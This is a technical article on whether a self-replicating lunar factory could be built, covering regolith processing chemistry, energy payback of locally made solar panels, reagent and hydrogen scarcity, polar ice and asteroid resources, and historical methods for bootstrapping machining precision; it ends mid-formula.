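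Unlike ore on Earth, lunar soil is already crushed, because meteorites have broken it up. Half of it by weight is finer than 0.07 millimeters. Shaw and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the crushing stage, which uses about 29 percent of the electricity in modern mining and processing. They would also skip the next stage, concentrating the useful minerals, because most methods need water, the dry ones reject the finest half of the soil, and 10 to 60 percent of the soil is impact glass with all the elements mixed together. They prefer a furnace that can take unprocessed soil.

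### Splitting molten soil with electricity

Molten regolith electrolysis extracts metal and oxygen from soil. Heaters first melt the soil at about 1,400°C, because solid regolith barely conducts electricity. Two electrodes then pass a current through the melt. At the positive electrode, the anode, oxygen gives up electrons and bubbles off as gas. At the negative electrode, metals gain electrons and collect as a liquid. The current also heats the melt, so the operators can turn the heaters down. In a working plant, they would tap off the metal and slag and add more soil. The process needs no added salt or acid, and a crust of frozen soil can hold the melt.

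Some metals are easier to separate from oxygen than others. The oxide energies that Acton lists imply minimum voltages at room temperature of about 1.3 volts for iron, 2.1 for silicon and 2.7 for aluminum. These voltages are lower at furnace temperatures, but their order stays the same, so a plant could in principle collect the metals one at a time by raising the voltage.

Engineers from NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the Houston company Lunar Resources ran the largest test of molten regolith electrolysis so far in late 2024. Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues presented the results in July 2026 in *Large-scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*. The reactor, LR-1, held 25 kilograms of simulant, a terrestrial imitation of lunar soil, inside a vacuum chamber. Tomaswick (2026), in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, reports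 that the heating took two days. Electrolysis then ran for nine hours at 45 volts and 210 amps, drawing at most about 9 kilowatts, and the melt passed 1,700°C.

LR-1 produced 575 grams of oxygen, at an average of about 70 grams an hour. That was 2.3 percent of the soil's mass, and only about a twentieth of the oxygen in the soil. The gas measured at most 80 percent oxygen by volume. The reported efficiency was 0.3 moles of oxygen per kilowatt-hour, or about 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Less than a tenth of the electricity did chemical work, and the rest became heat. A bigger reactor should be more efficient, since it would have less surface for its volume through which to lose heat.

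Forming each oxygen molecule releases four electrons, so a current of 210 amps can produce at most 564 grams of oxygen in nine hours. The reported 575 grams exceeds that limit, which suggests that the current was sometimes higher or that the oxygen figure is slightly too high. An earlier poster on the same test, by Meier, Olson and colleagues, gives 0.1 kilograms an hour, but that would have taken about 335 amps, so the later figure is more believable.

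The team got the metal out more crudely, by letting the melt freeze and cutting out a sample with a diamond bit made for drilling concrete. The oxygen released corresponds to half a kilogram of metal if the metal was all silicon, or 2 kilograms if it was all iron. Systems for feeding in soil, removing the products and reusing the reactor are still future work.

Meier and colleagues found that niobium from the anode had spread through the melt and made up about 10 percent of the atoms in the slice they analyzed. *Molten Regolith Electrolysis* (Toro Medina and Meier, 2024) had described the process as needing no consumables from Earth, which is true only if the anode lasts or the industry can make new ones. Shaw and colleagues note that metallurgists call iridium "inert" in such melts, although it corrodes by 7.7 millimeters a year. Katherine Faber of Caltech and colleagues have tried a hollow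 anode with a platinum core and a zirconia shell that lets oxygen through. All these anodes contain scarce metals, so they would be vitamins, supplied from Earth. *Overview of in-situ oxygen production technologies for lunar resources* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) considers a cheap, stable anode critical to using the method on the Moon.

### Hydrogen, carbon and sunlight

Hydrogen reduction works at lower temperatures, on the iron-titanium mineral ilmenite:

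FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

The plant then splits the water, keeps the oxygen and reuses the hydrogen. At 1,000°C, according to Acton, the reaction stalls once about 9 percent of the hydrogen has turned to steam, so the plant has to keep removing the steam and recirculating the hydrogen.

Eagle Engineering's *Conceptual Design of a Lunar Oxygen Pilot Plant* (1988) describes a plant of this type that would weigh 24.7 tons, including its power system, use 146 kilowatts and make 2 tons of oxygen a month. According to the equation, it would also produce about 7 tons of iron a month, or its own weight in three and a half months. But the iron would be mixed with titanium dioxide, and the designers treated recovering it as an optional extra. Ilmenite is also found mostly in the maria. *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026) warns that the method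 may suit the highlands and poles poorly, and the poles have the best sunlight.

Carbothermal reduction uses carbon to pull oxygen out of the soil as carbon monoxide. It works on soil from anywhere because it can break down silicates as well as ilmenite, but silicates require temperatures above about 1,600°C. Mirrors can supply this heat directly, which takes much less collecting area than generating electricity first. *Environmental Testing of a Fully Automated Carbothermal Reactor for Lunar Oxygen Production* (Haggerty, White and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a Sierra Space reactor in a thermal vacuum chamber in 2024. NASA later combined a solar concentrator, mirrors and control software in a prototype that produced carbon monoxide from simulated soil (*Sunlight Extracts Oxygen From Regolith Using Solar Chemistry*, 2026). Making a kilogram of silicon this way uses about 0.86 kilograms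 of carbon, and the plant has to recover nearly all of it.

Shaw and colleagues compare these methods with many others. The table gives their temperatures and products for the five they consider most promising.

| Process | Temperature | What has to be recovered or replaced | Metal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen reduction | 700–1,100°C | Hydrogen | Iron |
| Carbothermal reduction of silicates | Above 1,600°C | Carbon | Iron and iron-silicon alloy |
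| Molten regolith electrolysis | 1,300–2,000°C | Anodes | Iron and silicon |
| Electrolysis of solid soil in molten salt | 900–950°C | Salt, anodes | Mixed alloy |
| Vacuum thermal dissociation | 1,200–2,000°C | No reagents | Metal vapors |

The molten-salt method removes the most oxygen. *Characterization of metal products from the molten salt electrolysis* (Schild, Lomax and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 96 percent removal from mare simulant. In thermal dissociation, focused sunlight heats soil in a vacuum until the oxides break down, and the metals condense on cold surfaces. Shaw and colleagues favor thermal dissociation and molten regolith electrolysis for large-scale use because neither needs reagents. They are less favorable toward acid and fluorine processes, which include NASA's 1980 design.

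### From alloy to steel, wire and glass

Electrolysis and carbothermal reduction tend to give not steel but ferrosilicon, an iron-silicon alloy too brittle for most machine parts. Steelmakers can remove the silicon by adding oxygen or iron oxide to the melt, which turns the silicon into slag. They also have to watch for phosphorus, which passes from the soil into the iron and makes it brittle. For a doctoral thesis at Swinburne University in Australia, Singh (2025) made ferrosilicon from simulant and refined it into a strong, ductile "lunar steel". This is good evidence that the chemistry works, although a factory would still have to cast, roll and machine the steel.

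*System analysis of an ISRU production plant* (Guerrero-Gonzalez and Zabel, 2022) compared three plants for the lunar south pole, one making low-carbon steel, one ferrosilicon and one an aluminum-silicon alloy. The aluminum-silicon plant needed vacuum distillation after electrolysis. An industry that made both steel beams and aluminum cable might have to reproduce two of these plants, or one plant with a long refining line.

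Aluminum wire has to be fairly pure, because dissolved impurities reduce its conductivity. Calcium is another possible conductor. It oxidizes quickly in air, but that wouldn't matter in a vacuum. Glass is easier to make, since the leftover melt can be cast as bricks or drawn into fibers, though clear glass requires removing most of the iron.

In *Lunar Demandite*, Ellery (2022) argues that lunar minerals could, with some provisos, supply every functional material in a spacecraft. The methods for processing those minerals are much less advanced. Shaw and colleagues call the research still needed for industrial metal production "immense". They found that most studies deal with single reactors and don't address how to seal them against the vacuum, recover the gas from spent soil or tap molten metal automatically. According to Acton, metallurgical processes typically take 10 to 25 years to develop.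 Even on Earth, Alcoa spent $25 million on a plant to extract aluminum from anorthite, the main mineral in the lunar highlands, and soon shut it down because of technical problems.

The tests are also small. Early electrolysis experiments used 50 to 100 milligrams of melt, and later ones used 1 to 8 grams, according to *Oxygen and iron production by electrolytic smelting of lunar soil*. LR-1's 25 kilograms is far larger, and NASA called it "commercial scale". But the 1980 factory would have needed to process about 11 tons of soil a day, equal to about 440 LR-1 batches.

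Almost all these results come from simulant. Shaw and colleagues count seven series of tests that used magnets or electric fields to separate minerals in returned lunar samples. They also cite an experiment that produced water from returned samples, which is the first half of the hydrogen process. Nobody has yet made metal, glass or a solar cell from rock on the Moon or an asteroid. *Mini-ROXY*, a proposal for a small lunar experiment, says the first major step is to show that oxygen extraction works on the Moon, in low gravity and with real soil.

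### Solar cells from soil

Blue Origin has gone furthest toward energy closure with Blue Alchemist, a system meant to turn regolith into solar cells, wire and oxygen. *From moon dust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026) describes how the system uses molten regolith electrolysis to remove iron, then silicon, then aluminum. Blue Origin (2023) reported making solar cells from simulated regolith and purifying the silicon to more than 99.999 percent, which is enough for solar cells but far below the purity needed for chips.

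The cells also need glass covers. The company calculates that radiation would ruin bare cells within a few tens of days, while SpaceWar reports a claimed lifetime of more than a decade with covers made from the reactor's by-products. Blue Alchemist passed a NASA design review in September 2025. The company then planned to run the whole process in a vacuum chamber during 2026, turning simulant into a solar cell without human handling. Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* describes the silicon as pure enough for efficient cells but does not state their efficiency.

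A panel is useful for growth only if it soon repays the energy spent on making it. The LR-1 results allow a rough estimate. Taking a mole of oxygen from silica leaves a mole of silicon, which weighs 28 grams, so 0.3 moles per kilowatt-hour corresponds to 8.4 grams of silicon. For the panel, the German institute Fraunhofer ISE reported a silicon module for spacecraft in 2026 that weighs 64 grams, produces 15.6 watts and has an efficiency of 18.8 percent. If every gram of it took as much energy as LR-1's silicon:

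64 g ÷ 8.4 g per kWh ≈ 7.6 kWh

7.6 kWh ÷ 0.0156 kW ≈ 490 hours

A panel would take about 20 days of sunlight to generate the energy used to make it, or 41 days at a site that is dark half the time. This estimate is very optimistic because it leaves out the two days of heating, silicon purification and cell manufacturing, and assumes that all the current produced silicon. An early lunar panel might also be half as efficient and ten times as heavy, about the weight of a rooftop panel of the same area. Recovering the energy would then take a little over two years, or nearly seven if the omitted steps tripled the energy needed.

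Payback time limits how fast the industry can grow. Even if it spent all its power on making panels, it would need about 70 percent of one payback time to double its power supply. With a seven-year payback, doubling would take nearly five years, much too slow for the 1980 factory's schedule of one doubling every two calendar years. With a payback of 41 days, power would hardly limit growth.

### Two weeks of darkness

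A molten-rock furnace is difficult to shut down at night. Keeping LR-1 at 9 kilowatts through a two-week lunar night would take about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Batteries storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram, typical of good lithium-ion packs, would weigh 16 tons. Eagle Engineering's designers planned to stop mining at night and keep their plant on hot standby. Space Settlement Progress' *Modeling an ISRU-based energy storage system for sustainable lunar electricity production* describes another option, in which mirrors heat a large mass of regolith by day and the stored heat runs a Stirling engine at night.

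High ground near the poles gets sunlight most of the time. In October 2026, Blue Origin unveiled a 20-meter solar tower for the south pole, designed to provide more than 10 kilowatts (Dossett, 2026, *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity*). One tower could just about run LR-1. Blue Origin wants at least a megawatt for each settlement, which would take about a hundred towers, so most of the supply would have to be made locally.

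Nuclear power would work anywhere. NASA and the US Department of Energy aim to develop a lunar reactor by 2030, although *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* cautions that this is a goal, not a demonstrated readiness date. The reactor and its fuel would come from Earth. Ellery proposes copying Britain's Magnox reactors, which don't need enriched uranium but have to be large and use graphite to slow their neutrons.

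The first reactor of this general type, built in Chicago in 1942, needed about 350 tons of graphite and 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide to sustain a chain reaction, and it produced almost no power. Getting that much graphite from lunar soil with 124 parts per million of carbon would take 2.8 million tons of soil, or 700 years of digging at the 1980 factory's rate. Most lunar soil contains around one part per million of uranium or less, so the fuel would take tens of millions of tons of soil. A carbon-rich asteroid could supply the graphite from about 12,000 tons of rock, but meteorites of that type contain only about 8 parts per billion of uranium.

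## Which elements and chemicals would run short?

A ton of silicon solar cells needs only about a gram of phosphorus, based on figures in *Materials Refining for Solar Array Production on the Moon* (Landis, 2005). An ordinary cell depends on phosphorus or a similar element because it produces current at the junction between two layers, one containing traces of that element and the other traces of boron or aluminum. A factory with no phosphorus could join the silicon directly to a metal, but such cells have been less efficient.

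Other scarce elements never enter the product at all. The factory needs them in the acids and salts that extract something else.

### A year's supply from 4,000 tons of soil

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector* lists how much of each element the 1980 factory could expect in its yearly 4,000 tons of soil. The table compares its figures for six scarce elements with averages from *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014), which are based on samples from the American and Soviet landing sites. The ranges cover one standard deviation either way.

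| Element | 1980 assumption | In 4,000 tons | Sample average | In 4,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 50 ppm | 200 kg | 46 ppm | 184 kg (120–248) |
| Carbon | 100 ppm | 400 kg | 124 ppm | 496 kg (316–676) |
| Nitrogen | 100 ppm | 400 kg | 81 ppm | 324 kg (176–472) |
| Fluorine | 100 ppm | 400 kg | 70 ppm | 280 kg (92–468) |
| Chlorine | 20 ppm | 80 kg | 30 ppm | 120 kg (40–200) |
| Boron | 1 ppm | 4 kg | Not listed | – |

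NASA's assumptions hold up fairly well, though nitrogen and fluorine look scarcer than the team thought, and hydrogen may be too. *Availability Of Hydrogen* (2017) reports an average of 36 parts per million in 31 soils from the six Apollo sites, with a range of 3 to 60. The average would give 145 kilograms of hydrogen. All the samples in Crawford's averages come from low latitudes on the near side, and orbital measurements suggest that some highland areas exceed 100 parts per million.

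Most of the hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen in the soil came from the solar wind, which drives atoms into the surfaces of soil grains. Baking the soil at about 700°C releases most of the hydrogen. Crawford's figures imply that heating a cubic meter takes about 300 kilowatt-hours and yields 76 grams of hydrogen. Heating all 4,000 tons over a year would take about 80 kilowatts around the clock, a twentieth of the factory's nominal power, and mirrors could supply that heat.

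Boron is the least certain of the six. NASA's team did not know which lunar minerals contain it, so they could not specify how to extract it.

### What the acid requires

To separate metals from the soil, the team chose hydrofluoric acid, HF, which dissolves silicates. The reaction with silica is:

SiO₂ + 4HF → SiF₄ + 2H₂O

Heating drives off the silicon tetrafluoride, SiF₄, as a gas. The fluorides of calcium, aluminum, iron, magnesium and titanium stay behind, and the plant separates them by dissolution, precipitation, ion exchange and electrolysis. Sodium metal then removes the fluorine from each, leaving pure metal. Where the factory needs an oxide instead, for glass or furnace linings, steam converts the fluoride to oxide and regenerates the acid.

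This sequence adds several chemicals to the list. The sodium comes from electrolysis of molten sodium hydroxide, the steam is made from water, and one way of recovering silica uses ammonia, which is made with nitrogen. Hydrofluoric acid also attacks most ordinary tanks and pipes. The team proposed using special carbon steels that form a protective layer of iron fluoride, or linings of wax or plastic, which would require more carbon and hydrogen.

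The factory needs at most 4 kilograms of boron, to adjust the conductivity of its chips, but making it takes an even longer chain of steps. If the boron occurs as calcium borate, sodium carbonate turns it into borax, and sulfuric acid turns the borax into boric acid. Heat then drives out the water, and magnesium removes the oxygen. To purify the boron, the plant combines it with chlorine and passes the resulting gas, mixed with hydrogen, over a hot filament. Making the sulfuric acid requires a catalyst, traditionally platinum or vanadium. Both are rare on the Moon, so the team suggested iron oxide or powdered ceramic.

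The team expanded its list to 18 elements by following such chains. Structural metals and ceramics required nine: iron, aluminum, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, carbon, silicon and calcium. Electronics added oxygen, phosphorus and boron. The acid added fluorine, and the other process chemicals added hydrogen, nitrogen, sodium, chlorine and sulfur. The list omits copper, nickel, zinc and tungsten, so it is enough only if designers find substitutes for all four.

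### Ten kilograms of hydrogen to spare

The team called only hydrogen critical among the 18 elements. They estimated how much of eight hydrogen-bearing chemicals a new factory would need. Water took 39 percent of the year's hydrogen, ammonia 27 percent and sulfuric acid 10 percent. Together, the eight chemicals took 95 percent, leaving 5 percent, or 10 kilograms, for spills and leaks. That 5 percent looks like what was left over, since the team gave no evidence that a plant could keep its losses so low. The budget also includes no hydrogen for plastics, rubber or oil.

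The eight chemicals need 190 kilograms of hydrogen before any losses. At the sample averages, the soil would yield only 184 or 145 kilograms, even with perfect extraction. At the 93 percent extraction that Freitas and Zachary assumed, the factory would have to process 4,700 to 5,900 tons of soil to get its 200 kilograms. It could do that with somewhat more digging and heating. Losing its 700 kilograms of water in an accident would be harder to make up for, because that water contains 39 percent of a year's hydrogen.

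NASA's team suggested other ways out, such as mining soil rich in ilmenite, which might hold more hydrogen, or accepting small shipments from Earth.

### Why recycling is not enough

Even perfect recycling would only keep an existing factory going. Each copy needs a stock of reagents of its own, and the factory has to find that stock as well as replace its losses. If a plant holds a stock S, loses a fraction *l* of it in each cycle, and runs *n* cycles in one doubling time, then:

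New reagent needed per copy = S × (1 + *l* × *n*)

The 1980 factory's acid plant weighs 2.5 tons, holds 90 kilograms of fluorine and produces about 91 tons of material in a working year, the factory's planned doubling time. Dissolving soil takes two fluorine atoms for each oxygen atom, or about a kilogram of fluorine per kilogram of soil. To dissolve even 91 tons of soil in that year, the 90 kilograms of fluorine would have to be recycled about 1,000 times, or once every nine hours of operation.

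| Fluorine lost per cycle | To replace losses | To fill the copy's plant | Total | Soil needed at 70 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 kg | 90 kg | 99 kg | 1,400 tons |
| 0.1% | 90 kg | 90 kg | 180 kg | 2,600 tons |
| 0.2% | 180 kg | 90 kg | 270 kg | 3,900 tons |
| 1% | 900 kg | 90 kg | 990 kg | 14,000 tons |
| 2% | 1,800 kg | 90 kg | 1,890 kg | 27,000 tons |

The factory could therefore stay within its 4,000 tons of soil only if it recovered at least 99.8 percent of its fluorine in every cycle. The limit for hydrogen is nearly the same. The acid would carry almost 5 tons of hydrogen around the loop in a year, so losing 0.2 percent per cycle would use up the 10 kilograms to spare. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water, but that is a different and simpler job.

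Growing more slowly wouldn't help much. A factory that takes four years to make the same 91 tons still runs about 1,000 cycles, and its seals leak for four years instead of one.

Tests give some reason to expect reagent losses. *Processing Lunar Soils for Oxygen and Other Materials* describes experiments in which Kesterke dissolved soil-like material in molten fluorides and passed a current through the melt. Lithium fluoride escaped from the cell as fumes, and Kesterke concluded that recovering the fluorides from the spent bath would be prohibitively complex. Processing plants on Earth can tolerate such losses because they can buy replacements. A 1980 paper in *Space Solar Power Review* lists the lack of "expendable halogens, acids and bases" among the constraints on processing lunar ore.

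### Ice at the poles

The richest known source of lunar hydrogen is ice near the poles, where some crater floors have had no direct sunlight for about 4 billion years. In October 2009, NASA crashed an empty rocket stage into one of these craters, Cabeus, and flew the LCROSS spacecraft through the debris. Its instruments indicated that the soil was about 5.6 percent water by mass, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. They also detected ammonia, sulfur compounds and carbon-bearing gases such as carbon dioxide and methane.

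If the soil is 5.6 percent water, 32 tons of it would supply the factory's 200 kilograms of hydrogen. If the soil also holds about six molecules of ammonia for every hundred of water, as the measurements suggested, about 150 tons would supply 400 kilograms of nitrogen. But LCROSS sampled a single spot, and the ice may be very unevenly distributed.

Estimates of the water in the Moon's shadowed regions differ widely. *Don't Get Your Hopes Up for a City on the Moon* (Gough, 2026) cites 1.6 to 4.5 million tons for Shackleton crater alone. *No cities on the Moon* (McDowell, 2026), written with the astronomer Martin Elvis, uses a generous figure of a billion tons for all the shadowed regions. By its calculation, a million people who recycled 98 percent of their water would use up that supply in about a century. *Moon Cities Could Face a Surprisingly Serious Water Problem* (Elvis, 2026) puts current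 estimates at about one-thirtieth of a billion tons.

The calculation is for a human population, which uses far more water than a factory without people would. It implies that each resident loses nearly 10 tons of water a year. A new 100-ton factory would need 200 kilograms of hydrogen, which could be extracted from 1.8 tons of water. If the poles have 33 million tons of ice, recovering just 1 percent of it would provide enough hydrogen for more than 180,000 such factories. Burning the hydrogen as rocket fuel would use it up much faster.

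Access is a bigger problem for a small seed. Many of the shadowed crater floors stay below –163°C, and excavators there would need power from a reactor, a cable or a beam from the rim. Elvis and McDowell also point out that nobody will know how much ice is recoverable until someone examines how it is mixed with the soil. *Micro Cold Traps on the Moon* (2020) finds that small shadows, some less than a centimeter across, add substantially to the area where ice could survive. A machine might reach these without descending into a deep crater, but it would have to visit a great many of them.

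### What asteroids have that the Moon lacks

Two missions have brought back material from carbon-rich asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams from Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 122 grams from Bennu in 2023. The Bennu material is about 4.6 percent carbon, 0.9 percent hydrogen and 0.24 percent nitrogen, and Ryugu's is broadly similar. Less than 170 tons of rock like Bennu's would contain all the carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen the factory needs in a year.

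Both samples also contain salts that formed as salty water dried up inside a larger parent body. The Bennu salts include sodium carbonate, phosphates, sulfates, chlorides and fluorides. A factory could wash some of these out with water instead of breaking down rock with acid. But the salts are minor components, and a few grams can't show whether an asteroid has deposits worth mining.

In the table, the hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen figures for asteroids come from Bennu. The others come from meteorites that resemble it.

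| Element | Average lunar soil | Carbon-rich asteroid | Richer lunar source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 46 ppm | 9,000 ppm | Polar ice |
| Carbon | 124 ppm | 46,000 ppm | Gases frozen with polar ice |
| Nitrogen | 81 ppm | 2,400 ppm | Ammonia in polar ice |
| Fluorine | 70 ppm | About 60 ppm | Phosphate minerals |
| Chlorine | 30 ppm | Roughly 100–700 ppm | Phosphate minerals |
| Boron | About 1 ppm | 0.5–0.9 ppm | None known |
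| Copper | 14 ppm | About 130 ppm | None known |

Asteroids are far better sources of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen than the Moon, and noticeably better sources of copper. They offer little advantage for fluorine and none for boron. The Moon is richer in some other elements, especially in rocks called KREEP, which formed from the last liquid left when the young Moon's magma ocean solidified. KREEP deposits contain 180 parts per million of neodymium, which is used in strong magnets, compared with less than 8 in carbon-rich asteroids, according to Ellery. *Early loss, fractionation, and redistribution of chlorine in the Moon* (2018) estimates that the original KREEP liquid contained 25 to 170 parts per million of chlorine.

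On Earth, hot water moving through rock has concentrated copper and many other metals into ore. Crawford notes that this can't have happened on the Moon. But volcanic gases may have concentrated fluorine, chlorine, sulfur and zinc in lunar ash, and orbiting spacecraft have found more than a hundred possible ash deposits. Ice is found at the poles, KREEP mostly on the near side, and ilmenite in certain maria, so the best lunar sites for different elements are far apart.

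### Moving material between them

Rivkin and DeMeo's *How Many Hydrated NEOs Are There?* (2018) estimates that about 700 near-Earth asteroids with water-bearing minerals are easier to reach on a round trip than the Moon's surface. Only about 17 are more than a kilometer across. Both numbers could be off by half, because astronomers have identified very few such asteroids directly. Trips take months or years, and a given asteroid may pass close to Earth only once in many years.

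Landing the material on the Moon would use a lot of hydrogen, the element the factory lacks. A lander arriving slowly from deep space has to shed about 2.5 kilometers per second. If it burns hydrogen and oxygen, it uses nearly 0.8 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it sets down, including its own structure. That propellant contains 0.11 kilograms of hydrogen, about as much as a kilogram of water does. Importing water this way would therefore consume about as much hydrogen as it delivered, and importing raw Bennu-like rock would consume about twelve times as much as it delivered.

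Refined copper is a better cargo. Landing a kilogram on the Moon would use the hydrogen in 2.4 tons of average lunar soil, while extracting a kilogram there takes 70 tons of soil. But refining it on the asteroid would require a mine, a smelter and a propellant plant there, which is most of a second seed.

Ellery would keep the factory on the Moon, partly because useful materials are scattered among asteroids in different orbits. He suggests moving asteroids with mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that throw rock backward for thrust, and landing them softly on the Moon. His plan relies on asteroid material for full closure, so the industry would have to build and fuel a mining fleet to replace shipments from Earth.

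### Using fewer reagents

One way to prevent these shortages is to avoid wet chemistry. Molten regolith electrolysis does this, but it uses up its anodes. Designers can also replace some scarce elements. Landis proposes replacing copper with aluminum in wiring, and boron with aluminum in one layer of the solar cell. Chips are harder to simplify because making them requires a range of special gases.

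Landis also replaces hydrofluoric acid with fluorine gas, so the main process uses no hydrogen. The fluorine travels to the Moon safely locked up in potassium fluoride, KF, and then goes through this sequence:

1. An electric current splits the molten salt into potassium and fluorine at 676°C.
2. The fluorine reacts with soil at 500°C, releasing oxygen and forming silicon tetrafluoride and metal fluorides.
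3. A condenser separates the silicon tetrafluoride from the oxygen, and an electrically heated gas, or plasma, breaks it into silicon and fluorine.
4. Potassium takes the fluorine from the iron, aluminum and titanium, leaving the metals and potassium fluoride.
5. Potassium oxide does the same for calcium and magnesium, leaving their oxides for glassmaking.

All the fluorine ends up as fluorine gas or potassium fluoride, ready for another cycle. The process works on ordinary soil from anywhere, an advantage for a seed that can't prospect. Its weakness is that fluorine can remain in the products. Fluorine and oxygen boil only 5°C apart, so the plant may have to distill them repeatedly, and any fluorine left in the oxygen or the slag is lost. Landis avoids one method of purifying aluminum because it could waste fluoride.

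Burt, in *Lunar Mining of Oxygen Using Fluorine*, proposes a similar process based on sodium fluoride. Geochemists have long used fluorine to extract oxygen from small mineral samples, so the first step works. Most of the other steps were untested when Burt described them. The hardest part is making an electrode that survives hot fluorine, which attacks nearly every ordinary conductor, including platinum. Burt suggested calcium fluoride with added rare-earth elements.

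Ellery's "lunar industrial ecology" is more ambitious. It links dozens of reactions so that the waste from one supplies another, and he describes it as recycling all reagents. Hydrochloric acid, for example, dissolves the highland mineral anorthite:

CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8HCl → CaCl₂ + 2AlCl₃ + 2SiO₂ + 4H₂O

This is a simplified version that leaves out the water that binds to the aluminum chloride. Heating the aluminum chloride recovers six of the eight units of acid. The other two are in the calcium chloride, which the factory uses as a molten salt for extracting metals. But the factory needs only a limited amount of that salt, and each ton of anorthite puts about 255 kilograms of chlorine into it, as much as 8,500 tons of average soil contains. The factory therefore has to convert almost all the calcium chloride back into acid. Ellery gives a reaction for this that runs at 380 to 500°C and at least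 230 times atmospheric pressure.

His reactions show that a closed loop is chemically possible, but they do not give a recovery rate. The fluorine example shows that the difference between recovering 98 and 99.8 percent decides whether the loop can grow. Some elements also leave the loop for good, such as the carbon in silicone rubber and silicone oil. A kilogram of either contains about a third of a kilogram of carbon, which takes 2.6 tons of soil to replace.

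### How small a shipped stock could be

Shipping the first stock of reagents from Earth would add little to the launch mass. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* implies about 190 kilograms of fluorine, hydrogen and sodium for the 2.5-ton acid plant, running at nine hours per cycle. At the same pace, Burt's process would need about 275 kilograms of sodium fluoride or 170 of lithium fluoride. Landis's salt mixture would weigh at least 440 kilograms, because it includes other fluorides that lower the melting point. Slower cycles would require more in each case. If any of these plants lost 0.1 percent of its fluorine per cycle, replacing the losses for ten working years would take another 900 kilograms of fluorine, which would weigh 2 tons if shipped as sodium fluoride.

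A seed could also bring its whole first-year supply of the six scarce elements, about 1.5 tons. Ammonia and plastic could carry most of the hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon with almost no wasted mass. This would take up only about 1.5% of a 100-ton seed's mass, and none of the six would have to be extracted at the start.

Growth increases the amount needed, because each new factory requires the same supply as the first. Five doublings would produce 31 more factories and require about 46 more tons, nearly half the mass of the original seed. To keep doubling, an industry would soon have to extract hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and fluorine locally. It could wait much longer to extract boron, since 130 kilograms would be enough for all 32 factories.

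## Could crude equipment make precise machines?

Industry became more accurate over time, even though machines can pass their errors on to the parts they make. A lathe cuts a part by moving a tool along guide rails, so any bend in the rails appears in the part. If a factory only built each new lathe on the last one, every generation would inherit the old errors and add some of its own. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, was delighted with a steam cylinder that was true to within the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimeter. The Manchester engineer Joseph Whitworth had no more accurate machine to copy, but by 1871 he had a workshop machine that measured to 1/40,000 of an inch, or about 0.6 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), according to the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine*.

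### Copying and correcting

Suppose a lathe has an error of E micrometers, and building a copy of it adds another *a* in the same direction. With pure copying, the new lathe has an error of E + *a*. Now suppose the builder checks the new lathe against an independent reference and removes a fraction *c* of the error, but the check itself is wrong by *m*. In the worst case:

Next error = (1 − *c*) × (E + *a*) + *m*

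The table gives the error in micrometers when each copy adds 10, the builder removes 80 percent, and the check is wrong by 1.

| Generation | Copying only | With correction | With correction, crude start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the added errors pointed in random directions, the error from copying alone would reach only about 33 micrometers after ten generations, but it would still be rising. With correction, the error settles at the same floor from either start. A crude seed therefore needs a few more generations of work, but its final accuracy is no worse. In this example, an instrument ten times better would lower the floor only to 2.6 micrometers, while removing 95 percent of the error would lower it to 1.6.

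If the factory also copied its reference each generation, and each copy was a micrometer less accurate than the last, the lathes would eventually lose about 1.25 micrometers of accuracy per generation. So the factory needs references it can make without relying on an older one.

### Three plates

A flat surface is one such reference. Machinists use flat plates to check straightedges and the beds of machine tools, and they can make the plates with little equipment. They spread a thin film of color on one plate, rub another against it, and scrape away the high spots that the color marks.

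Two plates are not enough, because a domed plate fits a hollow one perfectly. The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes how Whitworth, following the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay, matched three. Suppose plate A has a dome 20 micrometers high and plate B has a hollow that fits it. A machinist who makes plate C to fit A gives it the same hollow as B. When B and C meet face to face, there is a gap of 40 micrometers in the middle, and the error is obvious. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the three domes, with hollows counted as negative, a fit between every pair requires:

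*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0

The only solution is zero for all three.

This test can miss a saddle-shaped error. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* points out that three identical saddle shapes also fit one another if the machinist always matches them in the same orientation. Rotating one plate by 90 degrees exposes the error.

Whitworth may not have invented the method. Grace's Guide credits him with using color and scraping in the 1830s, but notes a claim that others had already ground plates in threes, with less accurate results. The work took patience and good eyesight. An old workshop manual, *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, recommends a paper screen to cut the glare that hides small patches of color on the metal. A robot with a camera would have the same problem.

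### Mirrors, screws and circles

Rubbing can also produce accurate curves. Amateur astronomers make telescope mirrors by sliding one glass disc over another by hand, with abrasive between them, and the two end up as matching spheres accurate to tens of nanometers. Schaan (2026), in *From Rock Tumbling to Telescope Mirror Grinding*, explains why. High spots carry more pressure and wear faster. The wear evens out only when the surfaces stay in contact throughout the stroke, and only planes and spheres can slide over each other in every direction without opening a gap. Small bumps fade on a timescale of tens of minutes to an hour. An error as wide as the disc takes longer by a factor of:

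(32/π²) × (disc radius ÷ stroke radius)²

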